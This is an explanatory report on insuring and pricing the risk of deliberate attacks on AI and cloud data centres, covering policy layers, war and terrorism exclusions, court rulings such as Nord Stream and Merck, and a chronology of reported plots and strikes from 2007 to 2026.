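# Insuring and Pricing the Risk of Deliberate Attack on AI Data Centres

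## How data centres are insured and how they have been attacked

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Companies insure their data centres much as they would a factory or a port, against fire, storm, flood, breakdown and the loss of income while a damaged site stands idle. Deliberate physical attack was for a long time a minor item on that list. Police had stopped a few plots, and small groups had burned cables and a building site. Then in March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and by October Russia and Ukraine were striking each other's data centres. Insurers now have to price a kind of loss they have hardly ever paid for. Meanwhile, technology companies are building sites that can cost more than $20 billion each for frontier AI compute (the data centres, chips, power and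 cooling behind the most capable AI models).

### From the owner to the reinsurer

An imaginary cloud site has buildings, power supply and cooling worth $800 million and servers and chips worth $1 billion, and it earns $200 million a year. The owner declares these figures to insurers, and their sum, $2 billion, is the total insured value.

The owner of a site this size usually approaches insurers through a broker such as Marsh or Aon, which describes the site to the market and collects offers. One insurer, the lead, studies the risk most closely, negotiates the policy wording and quotes a price. Other insurers, the followers, then take shares on the lead's terms, such as 5% or 10% each, until the whole risk is covered.

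Suppose the owner buys $1 billion of cover. The owner bears the first $10 million of any loss, which is the deductible. The broker arranges the cover above that in layers, each of which pays for losses between a lower and an upper amount. The first layer covers $100 million, the next $400 million and the top one $500 million. A fire that destroys $300 million of equipment costs the owner $10 million, uses up the first layer and takes $190 million from the second. A follower with 5% of the second layer pays $9.5 million, and the insurers on the top layer pay nothing. Because small losses are more common than large ones, insurers on the bottom layer charge more for each dollar they put at risk. They measure this by the rate on line, which is the premium for a layer divided by the most that the layer can pay. A premium of $1.5 million for the first layer is a rate on line of 1.5%, and a premium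 of $2 million for the second is a rate of 0.5%.

A $2 billion site might have only $1 billion of cover, usually because the cover is based on the probable maximum loss, the largest loss an insurer plans for from one event under a stated scenario. For man-made accidents, the scenario typically involves one building or part of one, according to *Insuring AI* (2026), a study by Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers. Banks that lend to data-centre projects demand cover for the full cost of construction, but they do not always get it. Capacity, the most that insurers together will agree to pay on one site or event, is limited to about $8.5 billion for projects worth up to $25 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*.

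Business interruption cover replaces the income an owner loses, and the extra costs it pays, while a damaged site cannot operate. The imaginary site earns about $550,000 a day, so a six-month closure would cost about $100 million. Some policies cover only losses after the first 12 or 24 hours of disruption. The cover also usually requires physical damage at the insured site. If someone damages the public grid several miles away and the site loses power, the owner needs an extension for failure of supply to be covered, and this often has a lower limit.

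Insurers in turn buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. If the lead holds 20% of the second layer, its share of the fire is $38 million. If it also has a contract under which a reinsurer pays anything above $20 million from one event, the reinsurer pays $18 million. Both worry about accumulation, which is exposure to many losses at once because insured sites share a location, a conflict or an attacker. Swiss Re warns that owners sometimes insure the building, the equipment and the power plant in separate programmes, so an insurer may hold a share of each without noticing that a single event could bring claims on them all.

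An attack may not be covered at all, because ordinary property policies contain a war exclusion, a clause that removes cover for losses connected with war. Owners who want to fill that gap buy political violence insurance, a specialist policy that covers some or all of terrorism, sabotage, riot, insurrection and war.

### The size of the market

Data centre insurance premiums total about $10.6 billion a year worldwide and are forecast to reach $24.2 billion by 2030. Swiss Re published the forecast, citing the broker Aon in a footnote, but the press usually attributes it to Swiss Re. The total includes all types of cover, with no separate figure for deliberate attack.

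Construction is driving the growth. Forecasts put the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple above $600 billion, with about three quarters going to AI hardware and data centres. A single project can cost more than $20 billion to build, and chips and other technology can double that. Premiums look small against these values. One loss that exhausted an $8.5 billion insurance programme would consume four fifths of the annual premium for all the world's data centres.

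Most of what insurers know about losses comes from accidents. The property insurer FM reviewed 15 years of claims and found that fire accounted for 10.9% of loss events but 42.3% of the cost, while water and other liquids accounted for nearly 24% of the cost. Power supply problems are the main cause of outages, at 45% in a survey by the Uptime Institute, a body that certifies data centres. These figures are useful for assessing the risk of fire at an older cloud site, but they contain almost no information about deliberate attempts to destroy one.

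### What sets a training campus apart

A cloud provider rents computing to thousands of customers and designs its network expecting that a building will sometimes fail. Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", physically separate data centres with their own power, networking and cooling, so that customers can spread their work across zones and keep running if one fails. At a frontier training campus, by contrast, tens of thousands of chips work on the same model at once, and the developer puts them close together because they constantly exchange results.

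AI data centres concentrate much more insured value in each building. A rack of traditional servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while a rack of AI servers can draw more than 100, and the price of the equipment rises with the power. Because so many of the chips are in a single building, one event can cause a loss that a cloud provider would suffer only if several of its sites burned down.

Chips of this kind are also hard to buy, so an AI developer that loses them may have to queue behind other buyers for new processors, transformers and cooling equipment. Hindustan Times argues that bottlenecks throughout the AI supply chain would lengthen any interruption. In the worked example above, each extra month of interruption adds nearly $17 million to the claim, not counting the cost of replacing the chips.

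While a damaged campus is out of service, small facilities near users can take over some computing tasks, but Mint notes that they cannot replace the large clusters that advanced training requires. A developer that loses a campus therefore needs another one, and few exist. Insurers also have little experience to draw on, because only a few of the new generation of sites are fully operational.

The comparison favours the training campus in some respects. A site that only trains models has few outside customers, so its loss need not immediately stop bank payments or taxi apps, and its owner can keep copies of a half-trained model elsewhere. But nearly all the completed attacks described below hit cloud and telecoms sites or the grid, so they are direct evidence of what an attack does to a data centre but apply to frontier training campuses only by analogy.

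### Plots and threats

*Media and communications* (2026), from Britain's state-backed terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, includes a short list of cases. The oldest plot listed dates from 2007, when press reports described an al-Qa'ida-affiliated cell targeting the Telehouse Europe facility in London. The cell's exact intentions remain unclear.

In the best-documented plot, Seth Aaron Pendley, 28, planned to bomb a data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the Internet" and unknowingly took his plans to an undercover FBI officer. Police arrested him in April 2021, before he had damaged the data centre, and he received a ten-year prison sentence that October.

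In February 2025 prosecutors in Memphis charged a 25-year-old man with an act of terrorism for allegedly threatening to burn down a data centre belonging to xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded. His motive is unclear. The case is limited to an alleged threat and a charge, but it is the only one on Pool Re's list that concerns a site built to train frontier models.

The same list includes Brandon Russell's plot to attack Maryland's electricity grid. Russell, whom Pool Re describes as an adherent of extreme right-wing ideology, was sentenced in August 2025 to 20 years in prison for conspiracy. At his trial, prosecutors estimated the damage he might have caused at about $70 million. Foiled plots like this produce no insurance claims, so they add nothing to a table of past losses. Insurers can include them in a price only by using an estimate of how often people attempt attacks and how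 often they fail.

### Arson and sabotage by small groups

The damage done by non-state attackers so far has been to power grids and building sites. In April 2013 attackers disabled 17 transformers at a substation in San Jose, California, that carried power to Silicon Valley. Nobody has established who they were or whether they were targeting technology companies.

In November 2025 a fire damaged the construction site of an AI campus at the Equinix data centre in Meudon, just outside Paris. Equinix rents out data-centre space, and the campus was to provide the dense power and cooling that AI training needs. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) attributes the arson to an insurrectionary anarchist cell, which accused Equinix in a statement of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. He does not give the cost of the damage or the length of any delay. Because the site was unfinished,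 a loss there would fall on construction cover, at a stage when the expensive chips have often not arrived and there is no operating income to interrupt.

The Berlin attack of January 2026 had larger effects but was less direct. Attackers damaged power cables and left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without electricity. An anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility and named the fossil fuel industry and AI developers' power-intensive data centres among its targets. No data centre is among the known victims. If the attack had shut one down, its owner would have had an interruption without any damage on site, which a standard business interruption clause does not cover.

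Attacks on other kinds of site give some idea of the possible losses. The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure since 2011. In 2024 it sabotaged the power supply to Tesla's factory at Grünheide, which stopped production for several days. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. In 2025 anarchists burned power pylons that served the Adlershof technology park in Berlin, cutting electricity to tens of thousands of households for days and causing tens of millions of euros of damage. Saboteurs in Grenoble in 2022 declared that their targets were a microelectronic components company and a semiconductor company, but they also blacked out hundreds of other businesses. An underwriter can use these figures for a data centre, but with some care, because data centres have backup generators and most car plants do not.

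Lubrano also warns that there is no comprehensive database of such attacks; existing ones classify them as "left-wing", "anarchist" or "right-wing", which obscures the motive. The number of attacks on data centres and their supply lines by small groups is therefore unknown, and is probably higher than the handful of cases reported in the English-language press. Some of the violence is not aimed at property. In April 2026 somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor, reportedly over a planned data centre. The shooting was a sign of local feeling, but property insurers would have had no part in it.

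### The Gulf, March to September 2026

State attacks are on a much larger scale. On the morning of 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli forces had killed Iran's supreme leader, Amazon reported a fire at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Cloudflare, which monitors internet traffic, dates the fire to when "objects" hit the building. Amazon first blamed the outage on connectivity and power problems. It then confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby drone strike had damaged another in Bahrain, as The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported.

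The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power. Fires followed, and the fire-suppression systems soaked equipment that the flames had not reached. Local fire departments shut off the mains and the generators while they worked. Fire, water and loss of power are also the leading causes in FM's accident claims and the Uptime Institute's outage survey, so an insurer's engineers would be familiar with each of them, but not with several sites suffering all of them in the same few days. About 60 AWS services went down, along with banks, payment companies and consumer businesses across the region.

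Two of the three availability zones in the UAE had been hit, and Amazon later acknowledged that the damage to its infrastructure "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". On 15 September, more than six months after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities or to one of the three UAE zones, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Amazon's AWS is unable to restore access to Bahrain*. Work on the other two UAE zones continued. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the data loss as permanent. Most customers had by then restarted elsewhere from backups, so their interruption was far shorter than Amazon's. AWS gave no date for reopening. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports only that the company promised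 further news on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain early in 2027.

Counts of the sites hit vary by source and by what is counted. The most common figure is three, which covers the two UAE sites and the one in Bahrain hit in the first days of March. The Associated Press used it on 3 March, in Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, and so did the United Nations' disarmament research institute in UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026). Sources still differ on when the Bahrain site was hit. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says debris damaged it on the morning of 1 March. sysdesign-wiki's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), a summary of Cloudflare's data, dates the hit to 2 March and adds another disruption there on 23 March.

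Counts of four and five come from counting different things. Amazon's September updates report damage in "multiple" zones in Bahrain, and a zone may contain more than one data centre. Adding a second Bahrain zone to the original three sites gives four. Counting every zone that Amazon lists as affected in both countries, including the third in the UAE, gives at least five. CNN's count, reported in udn's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險*, is also "at least five", but it covers data centres in the Gulf region attacked by either Iran or the United States. It therefore includes an Iranian centre that American forces fired on, and it extends into the summer, when Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain again. iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou* dates that second attack, this time with missiles, to 21 July. Iranian state media claimed that the site was "destroyed".

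Anyone who models attack frequency has to pick one of these units and use it throughout. The choice also affects claims, because deductibles and limits commonly apply to each event, and two strikes on one building in March and July are two events.

RUSI called the March strikes the first use of such force against public cloud infrastructure. UNIDIR called them the first documented deliberate military attack on commercial data centres, although doubts remain about what Iran meant to hit. Neither description covers government data centres, and a Russian missile had already destroyed a backup government site in Kyiv in February 2022.

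### Kyiv and Russia, September and October 2026

RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*, a Russian-language chronology, records that earlier strike as well as damage to an important Kyiv data centre in July 2026. The attacks became systematic in September, and within a few weeks Russian forces had struck, or claimed to have struck, facilities of about ten operators in the city, some more than once. Ukraine responded in October with strikes on Russian data centres. The table takes the Kyiv dates from RTVI, which relies in places on the Russian defence ministry, and the Russian dates from *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express.

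| Date (2026) | Site | Damage and outage |
|---|---|---|
| By 17 September | BeMobile, Kyivstar and De Novo, Kyiv | Temporary failures; most cloud services moved to backup sites |
| 20 September | BeMobile, Kyiv, again | Russian defence ministry's claim; no details of damage |
| 23 September | New Telco and United DC, Kyiv | Internet trouble for about 100,000 households |
| 24 September | Kyivstar and Parkovy, Kyiv | Disruption at a large bank |
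| 25 September | Datagroup and Cosmonova, Kyiv | Cosmonova's data centre closed for good; television channels disrupted |
| 27 September | Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | Russian defence ministry's claim; no details of damage |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Site halted |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules knocked out |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Site halted |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | Extent undisclosed |
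| 18 October | Data centre serving VKontakte, St Petersburg | Extent undisclosed |

The attack of 25 September also killed at least three people and injured seven in the surrounding district, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

The hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre completely on 23 September, but only about one customer in 20 noticed, because the company had already reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker in *Scientific American* that this had meant roughly doubling the firm's computing capacity. An insurance claim by MiroHost would show a total loss of property but only a small loss of income. Also in Kyiv, Cosmonova lost its premises on 25 September and stopped operating its data centre altogether.

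Yandex, Russia's nearest equivalent to Google, had fewer options. It ran most of its services, including a taxi service, a payment system and a large cloud business, from six main data centres (NDTV's *Ukraine Strike On 'Russian Google' Leaves Millions With No Access To Money* counts five). It regularly rehearsed losing one of them, but Ukraine hit three in four days. After the third strike Yandex Cloud switched to emergency operation, which one analyst in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* took to mean that it had no spare capacity left. Rehearsing the loss of one site is reasonable preparation for a fire or a failed transformer, because accidents at sites hundreds of kilometres apart are independent of one another. But an attacker can choose to hit several sites together, so an insurer who had worked out Yandex's probable maximum loss one site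 at a time would have made the same mistake as Yandex.

During the outages, shops, banks, news sites and an airport lost services that ran on Yandex's cloud, as did people with diabetes who relied on it for glucose monitoring. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reported that users in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food, and that some Yandex Pay customers could not access their money for days. Yandex restored most of its main cloud services fairly quickly by shifting work to other data centres in Russia.

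The damage to Yandex's AI facilities is the closest case on record to an attack on frontier AI compute. The three damaged sites housed all three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its models, two of them at Sasovo, including one that had ranked 19th in the world. The company has not disclosed their condition. Satellite images show serious damage to the buildings, and outside observers expect that fire and soot ruined much of the electronics. The machines used American Nvidia A100 processors, which are several generations old but hard for a Russian buyer to replace because of sanctions. Most experts in the Associated Press report expected repairs to take months, if not years. Mikhail Klimarev of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, doubted that Yandex could make the repairs at all.

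An American or Gulf developer would not face those sanctions, but it would face the same worldwide shortage of high-end chips, and a new training campus would have far more of them to replace. The Sberbank site hit on 14 October may be a similar case. The Associated Press calls it the bank's data centre and AI hub, while Mint says it is still under construction. An insurer would need to know whether the site was finished before estimating the loss.

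## Which insurance policy pays after an attack

An ordinary property policy would probably have paid nothing for the strikes on Kyiv, Sasovo or the Gulf, because almost all such policies exclude war. Attacks without an obvious military origin are harder to classify. Arson at a data centre may count as vandalism, terrorism, sabotage for a foreign state or a consequence of war. The classification can determine whether any policy pays, which one, and up to what limit.

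The owner first notifies every insurer that might be liable. Loss adjusters, who investigate claims, then work out what happened, including where the fire began and whether it was deliberate. Insurers next rely on police findings, forensic reports and any claim of responsibility to establish who did it and why. Finally, the insurers and their lawyers compare those facts with the definitions and exclusions in each policy. If the insurers disagree, the owner may wait years for an answer.

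Which policy pays depends a lot on who has to prove the cause of the damage. An "all risks" property policy covers any physical damage that it does not exclude, so the owner only has to show that the damage happened, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. A terrorism policy covers named causes, and the owner has to prove that one of them caused the damage. An owner who holds both could therefore be paid by neither insurer, if the property insurer persuades one court that a fire was probably terrorism and the terrorism insurer persuades another that it was probably the work of a government. Aviation insurers have a clause, AVS103, under which the all-risks and war insurers each advance half of the claim while they dispute which of them is liable. A data-centre owner could ask for something similar, or buy both policies from the same insurers.

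Whether a loss is classed as war can also change how much insurers pay. AerCap, an aircraft lessor, had jets stuck in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and sought roughly $2 billion under an all-risks clause. London's High Court awarded it just over $1 billion from its war-risks insurers, according to Claims Journal (2026), and those insurers have since received permission to appeal.

### The policies and their wording

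Ordinary property policies cover fire, whoever starts it, unless an exclusion applies. The usual war exclusion is very broad. In the policies on the Nord Stream 1 gas pipelines, it excluded damage "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through, or in consequence of war" and damage "by or under the order of any government", according to the judgment in *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A* (Moulder, 2026). Lyons and Cusworth, two lawyers at the firm Stewarts, write in *Nord Stream sabotage and the reach of war* that such wording is not uncommon in commercial policies.

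Insurers are wary of covering war on land because one war can destroy many insured buildings, and owners cannot move them out of the way. The market experts in the Nord Stream case agreed that in 2019 energy insurers generally gave war cover for floating property but not for fixed installations. One added that a buyer could still negotiate an exception.

Many property policies also exclude terrorism, an exclusion that spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Owners buy the cover back as an extension or as a separate terrorism and sabotage policy. Whether an act is covered depends partly on its motive. Under LMA3030, a standard London wording, it must be "committed for political, religious or ideological purposes". In the United States, the cover that insurers must offer by law also depends on the government certifying the act. LMA3030 excludes war and hostile acts by governments, so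 a terrorism policy does not replace war cover.

Insurers usually sell cover for strikes, riot, civil commotion and malicious damage together. Many property policies already include all four, although some insurers have removed them in countries with serious unrest. This cover would matter to a data centre if a protest against the site turned violent. The malicious damage part doesn't require a political motive, so it can also help when nobody can establish one.

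Full political violence insurance adds insurrection, revolution, civil war and war between states. It is the only policy described here that is meant to pay for damage from a missile or a military drone. But many wordings withdraw cover if war breaks out between any two of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brokers also use the name "political violence" for cheaper versions that leave out war, so an owner has to check which causes the policy lists.

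Cyber and property policies can both exclude a fire caused by a digital attack. Such attacks rarely cause physical damage, but in 2014 Germany's federal cybersecurity agency reported that intruders in a steelworks' network had badly damaged a blast furnace. Cyber policies mostly pay for restoring data and systems and for lost income, and usually exclude damage to buildings and machinery. Property insurers have added cyber exclusions. One London clause, LMA5400, still covers a fire caused by an accidental computer failure, but not one caused by a malicious act. An owner who wants cover for a fire caused by a hacker needs an extension to one of the two policies.

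### One fire, four possible culprits

In the earlier example, a fire destroys $300 million of equipment at an imaginary $2 billion cloud site. Suppose the owner has $1 billion of ordinary property cover that excludes war and terrorism, and a separate terrorism and sabotage policy with the same limit. Each policy has a $10 million deductible. The owner has no war cover.

| Who set the fire | Policy that would normally pay | Facts likely to be in dispute |
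|---|---|---|
| Disgruntled employee | Ordinary property | Whether the grievance was personal or political; whether senior management was involved |
| Anarchist cell | Terrorism and sabotage | Whether the motive was political; whether a claim of responsibility is genuine |
| Saboteur hired by a state | Full political violence, which this owner lacks | Who gave the order; whether the attack had a link to a war |
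| Military drone | Full political violence, which this owner lacks | Little about the cause; mostly the amount and the number of events |

A fire set by an employee is the simplest case. Property policies commonly exclude dishonest acts by staff, but many American forms make an exception for acts of destruction by employees. Under those forms, the owner pays the $10 million deductible and the property insurers pay $290 million. The insurers would have a defence if the company's own directors had arranged the fire. They would also closely examine what the employee had written beforehand, because if it included a manifesto against AI, the fire could count as terrorism rather than the result of a grievance, and the whole claim could move to another policy.

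Anarchist cells often reveal their motive in a statement. The one that followed the fire at Meudon, for example, left little doubt that the motive was political. After an unsolved attack with no statement, like the one on the San Jose substation, a property insurer would find it harder to rely on a terrorism exclusion, because it would first have to prove a political purpose.

The hardest case is a hired saboteur, who may be a local criminal paid by a stranger and unaware of which government, if any, was behind the attack. Moulder observed in passing that damage done by a non-state actor would not be damage "by" a government, although it could be damage "under the order of" one. A property insurer relying on those words would therefore need evidence of the order, and the best evidence may be intelligence that no government wants to release.

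That insurer could also rely on a common terrorism exclusion, NMA2920, which counts politically motivated acts on behalf of organisations "or government(s)" as terrorism. The owner would then claim on the terrorism policy, but that policy might exclude hostile acts by governments. Both insurers could be entitled to refuse the claim under their own wording, leaving the owner to bear the full $300 million. Broader political violence cover closes this gap, as would a terrorism policy that expressly included sabotage on behalf of a state.

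The drone damage leaves much less room for dispute. A war exclusion like Nord Stream's depends on what caused the damage, so it doesn't matter whether the drone's operator was aiming at the data centre or a nearby airbase. The clause would also exclude damage from falling debris and sprinkler water, because it includes indirect consequences.

### Nord Stream and the meaning of "indirectly"

In September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, explosions ruptured both lines of the Nord Stream 1 pipeline under the Baltic Sea. The operator, Nord Stream AG, a Swiss company majority-owned by Russia's Gazprom, claimed about €580 million from its insurers. Judge Moulder dismissed the claim in London's Commercial Court on 6 July 2026. She did not need to decide what the repairs would cost, so the court did not assess the €580 million figure.

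The policies had a section on terrorism, but Nord Stream accepted that it could not recover under that section if the insurers proved that an exclusion in the main property section applied. The case therefore depended on the war exclusion, especially the word "indirectly".

Insurance cover normally depends on the proximate cause of a loss, roughly the dominant or most effective one. Both sides agreed that this clause required less. Nord Stream argued that the war still had to be an "effective cause", with a connection of "real significance". Moulder held that the war only had to be a contributing factor that was "noticeable" or "specifically accountable" for the damage, even if it did not outweigh the other causes.

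Older cases show the limits of war exclusions. In 1916 an English court ruled on the death of an army officer hit by a train while he was inspecting sentries along a railway line, where the lights had been dimmed because of the war. His policy excluded deaths "directly or indirectly" caused by war, and the court upheld the exclusion. The judge thought the exclusion would probably not have applied if lightning had killed the officer in a camp that was not especially exposed to it. In 1919 another judge found that a burglary during an air raid was not a loss "occasioned by hostilities", even though the raid had made it easier. Moulder gave this case little weight because the policy did not mention indirect causes.

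She could apply the exclusion without naming the attacker because the experts had agreed on a short list of suspects: Russia, the United States, the Ukrainian state, or Ukrainians acting below the level of the state. For each, she assumed it was responsible and asked whether the war would have been a significant cause of its actions.

- Ukraine would have wanted to strike back and to cut off revenue that helped pay for the invasion. Before 2022 the fear of provoking Russia had held it back, and that fear no longer applied.
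- Ukrainians acting without the state would have had the same motives.
- Russia would have wanted to punish Germany for supporting Ukraine, or to force it to stop. Even Nord Stream's own expert accepted that Russia had no motive before the invasion.
- The United States had opposed the pipelines for years, but it would have been threatening Russia over the war and would have had less reason to fear escalation.

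The answer was the same every time, so the exclusion applied whoever had caused the damage. Moulder also accepted an alternative argument. According to *Nord Stream* (2026), an account by Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the insurers, she found no evidence of a government order but enough evidence of military involvement to treat the damage as done "by" a government.

In response, Nord Stream relied on standard shipbuilding clauses incorporated into the policy, which included war cover, and argued that the pipelines had been "launched" when they were laid on the seabed. Moulder held that the war clauses covered only floating property. Nord Stream also pointed to a provision that covered damage by order of a government, but she read it as limited to measures against pollution.

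On causation, Nord Stream argued that the pipelines were civilian property far from the fighting, that destroying them advanced neither side's war aims, and that Ukraine had been hostile to them for many years. Moulder answered that the war had probably contributed to the attack, because nobody had carried out such a plan in more than a decade of the pipelines' operation until seven months into the full-scale war.

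Nord Stream's best argument was that such a broad test would turn a war exclusion into a "diplomatic relations exclusion", because after February 2022 the war affected almost every relationship between European states. Moulder accepted that a causal link can become too remote, but thought this one was close enough. The same objection matters for data centres. If Russia paid somebody to burn a site in Paris because France was arming Ukraine, an insurer could use much the same reasoning to apply the exclusion. Lyons and Cusworth expect broad wording of this kind to give insurers significant scope to refuse claims far from any battlefield, and they cite the Middle East conflict as an obvious case.

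But an insurer could not always use this method. It worked because both sides accepted that only four candidates were plausible, and because Moulder rejected Nord Stream's objections and found a strong enough link between each candidate and the war. After an unexplained fire at a data centre, the candidates might also include an employee, an extortionist and a group that objects to AI. The insurer would have to rule them all out, or show that the war had influenced them too.

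Lyons and Cusworth report that the Commercial Court refused Nord Stream permission to appeal but gave it more time to ask the Court of Appeal directly. The judgment is a first-instance English decision, so it does not bind courts elsewhere. Lyons and Cusworth also point out that some policies have even looser wording. In an earlier case, the phrase "in connection with" required only a loose causal link, and the cause did not have to be significant.

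### Why Merck won

A war exclusion failed in the best-known recent American dispute. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and disabled about 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed on its all-risks property policies, which covered damage to data and software. The American government blamed the Russian military, and several insurers refused to pay, citing the war exclusion.

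Their policies excluded loss "caused by hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in 2021, and the state's Appellate Division upheld the ruling in *Merck & Co. v. ACE American Insurance Co.* in May 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a civilian company's accounting software did not qualify, whether or not a government was behind it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's Supreme Court could hear the case.

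The insurers lost the Merck dispute and won the Nord Stream one, although in both cases the court could reach a result without deciding who the attacker was. The outcomes differ mostly because the exclusions have different requirements. The Merck exclusion applies only if the harmful act was hostile or warlike and came from a government or its agents. The Nord Stream exclusion covers any damage that results from war, even indirectly and even if the attacker is a private group.

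Merck's insurers would have had a much better case if their policy had excluded the indirect consequences of war, as Nord Stream's did, because Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014 and NotPetya spread from Ukrainian software. Under Merck's clause, Nord Stream's insurers would have had to show that the explosions were the warlike act of a government or its agent. The possible involvement of a private Ukrainian group would have seriously weakened their case.

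Wording does not fully explain why the rulings differed. American courts tend to read exclusions narrowly and in favour of the policyholder, and the New Jersey case concerned computer code, while Moulder's concerned explosives. A drone strike on a data centre would probably fall under either exclusion. The wording matters much more for covert sabotage in a country that is officially at peace, where most frontier training campuses are located.

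### How certain the attribution has to be

An English court hearing an insurance claim after an attack decides what is more likely than not, and it may need to establish only the type of attacker or the reason for the attack. To convict someone of the same attack, a criminal court needs a high degree of certainty that this particular person is guilty.

German investigators concluded that a group of Ukrainian divers was the most plausible explanation for the Nord Stream explosions, according to Claims Journal's *Insurers Avoid $664 Million Hit From Nord Stream Pipeline Blasts* (2026). Prosecutors indicted Serhiy Kuznetsov, the group's suspected commander, on 1 July 2026, five days before the London judgment. He denies the charges, and his trial in Hamburg was due to begin at the end of October. The Hamburg court refused to let the pipeline companies join the prosecution, emphasising that a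 criminal trial was not a search for potential defendants in civil lawsuits, according to Bereziuk's *Hamburg court denies “Nord Stream” operatorsʼ request to participate*.

Waiting for a conviction, which may never come, would leave an owner without money to rebuild. Some cyber policies therefore set out what counts as evidence. Since March 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks, including those that significantly impair a state's ability to function. Under several of the model clauses, the first test is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located has blamed another state. This gives the parties some evidence to use, but it also makes a private claim depend partly on a government's diplomacy. A government might stay silent to avoid a confrontation, or accuse a rival on evidence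 that neither the owner nor the insurer can examine.

### Amazon's loss in the Gulf

Attribution would have been a minor issue for Amazon. Its Gulf losses were reportedly uninsured, and a standard property policy would have been of little use, because military drones struck the sites during a war between states. Even the exclusion in Merck's policy, which did not bar Merck's malware claim, would probably have applied.

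Amazon gave its cloud customers about $150 million in credits, according to press reports. These credits compensate customers for lost service and don't include the physical loss, which covers damaged buildings, power and cooling equipment, and servers ruined by fire and water. At the imaginary cloud site, which has $1.8 billion of buildings and equipment, damage to a tenth of the property would cost $180 million, not counting customer credits.

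The two kinds of loss would also fall under different parts of an insurance policy. With war cover in place, the property section would pay for repairs, subject to the deductible and the limit. Credits would fall under business interruption cover, and an insurer might not accept all of them. AWS's standard service agreements exclude failures caused by events outside its reasonable control, so an insurer could argue that Amazon had no obligation to give credits after a drone strike and did so as a commercial gesture.

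Amazon's customers could have had trouble claiming on their own policies. A bank in Dubai might have bought contingent business interruption cover, which replaces income lost because of damage at a supplier's premises. That cover normally pays only if the bank's own policy would have covered the same kind of damage at the bank. If the policy excluded war, the bank would have had no claim for the days when drone damage at Amazon's premises kept its payment systems down.

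## Estimating how much an attack would destroy

Insurers have to estimate the damage from an attack before one happens, because the estimate limits how much cover they can safely offer. They start with the value of each building and its contents. They then choose a few attack scenarios and give each one a damage share, the percentage of that value it would destroy. Finally, they estimate how long repairs would take and how much income the owner would lose in the meantime. These estimates all assume that the attack succeeds, and insurers estimate the chance of that separately.

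### A $20 billion campus

An imaginary AI campus has four buildings worth $5 billion each, including their power equipment, cooling and chips. AI data centres cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, so this $20 billion campus would have a capacity of about 400 megawatts. That is less than a tenth of the 5 gigawatts planned for one complex in the United Arab Emirates.

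Suppose nine in ten successful attacks destroy 5% of one building, and one in ten destroys 60%. The owner has bought a layer that pays the first $500 million of property damage, with no deductible.

| Damage to one building | Share of successful attacks | Property loss | Paid by the layer | Left with the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 in 10 | $250 million | $250 million | Nothing |
| 60% | 1 in 10 | $3 billion | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
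| Average | | $525 million | $275 million | $250 million |

The average loss is 0.9 × $250 million plus 0.1 × $3 billion, or $525 million. Severe attacks account for $300 million of this and for everything the owner has to bear. If they were twice as common, at one in five, the owner's average share would double to $500 million, but the layer's would rise only from $275 million to $300 million. A wrong estimate of severe attacks therefore matters much less to the insurers on this layer than to the owner or anyone who insures losses above $500 million.

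The probable maximum loss differs from these averages. Under the usual one-building convention for man-made events, it would be $3 billion here, or $5 billion if the insurer assumed that a whole building was lost. Storm modellers often define it by probability instead. *The big deal about data centers*, by Lederer, Blum and colleagues, uses the loss that a site should expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years. That definition works badly for attacks, because the campus's probable maximum loss would be zero if successful attacks on it were rarer than once in 1,000 years.

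Lederer and colleagues, who work for the risk-modelling company Moody's, ran their model on a hypothetical campus near Dallas and found that even the 1-in-1,000-year storm loss was only a fraction of the replacement cost. They suggest that owners and lenders could insure for less than the full value. That advice may not suit an owner worried about attacks, because an attacker, unlike a storm, can target the most expensive building.

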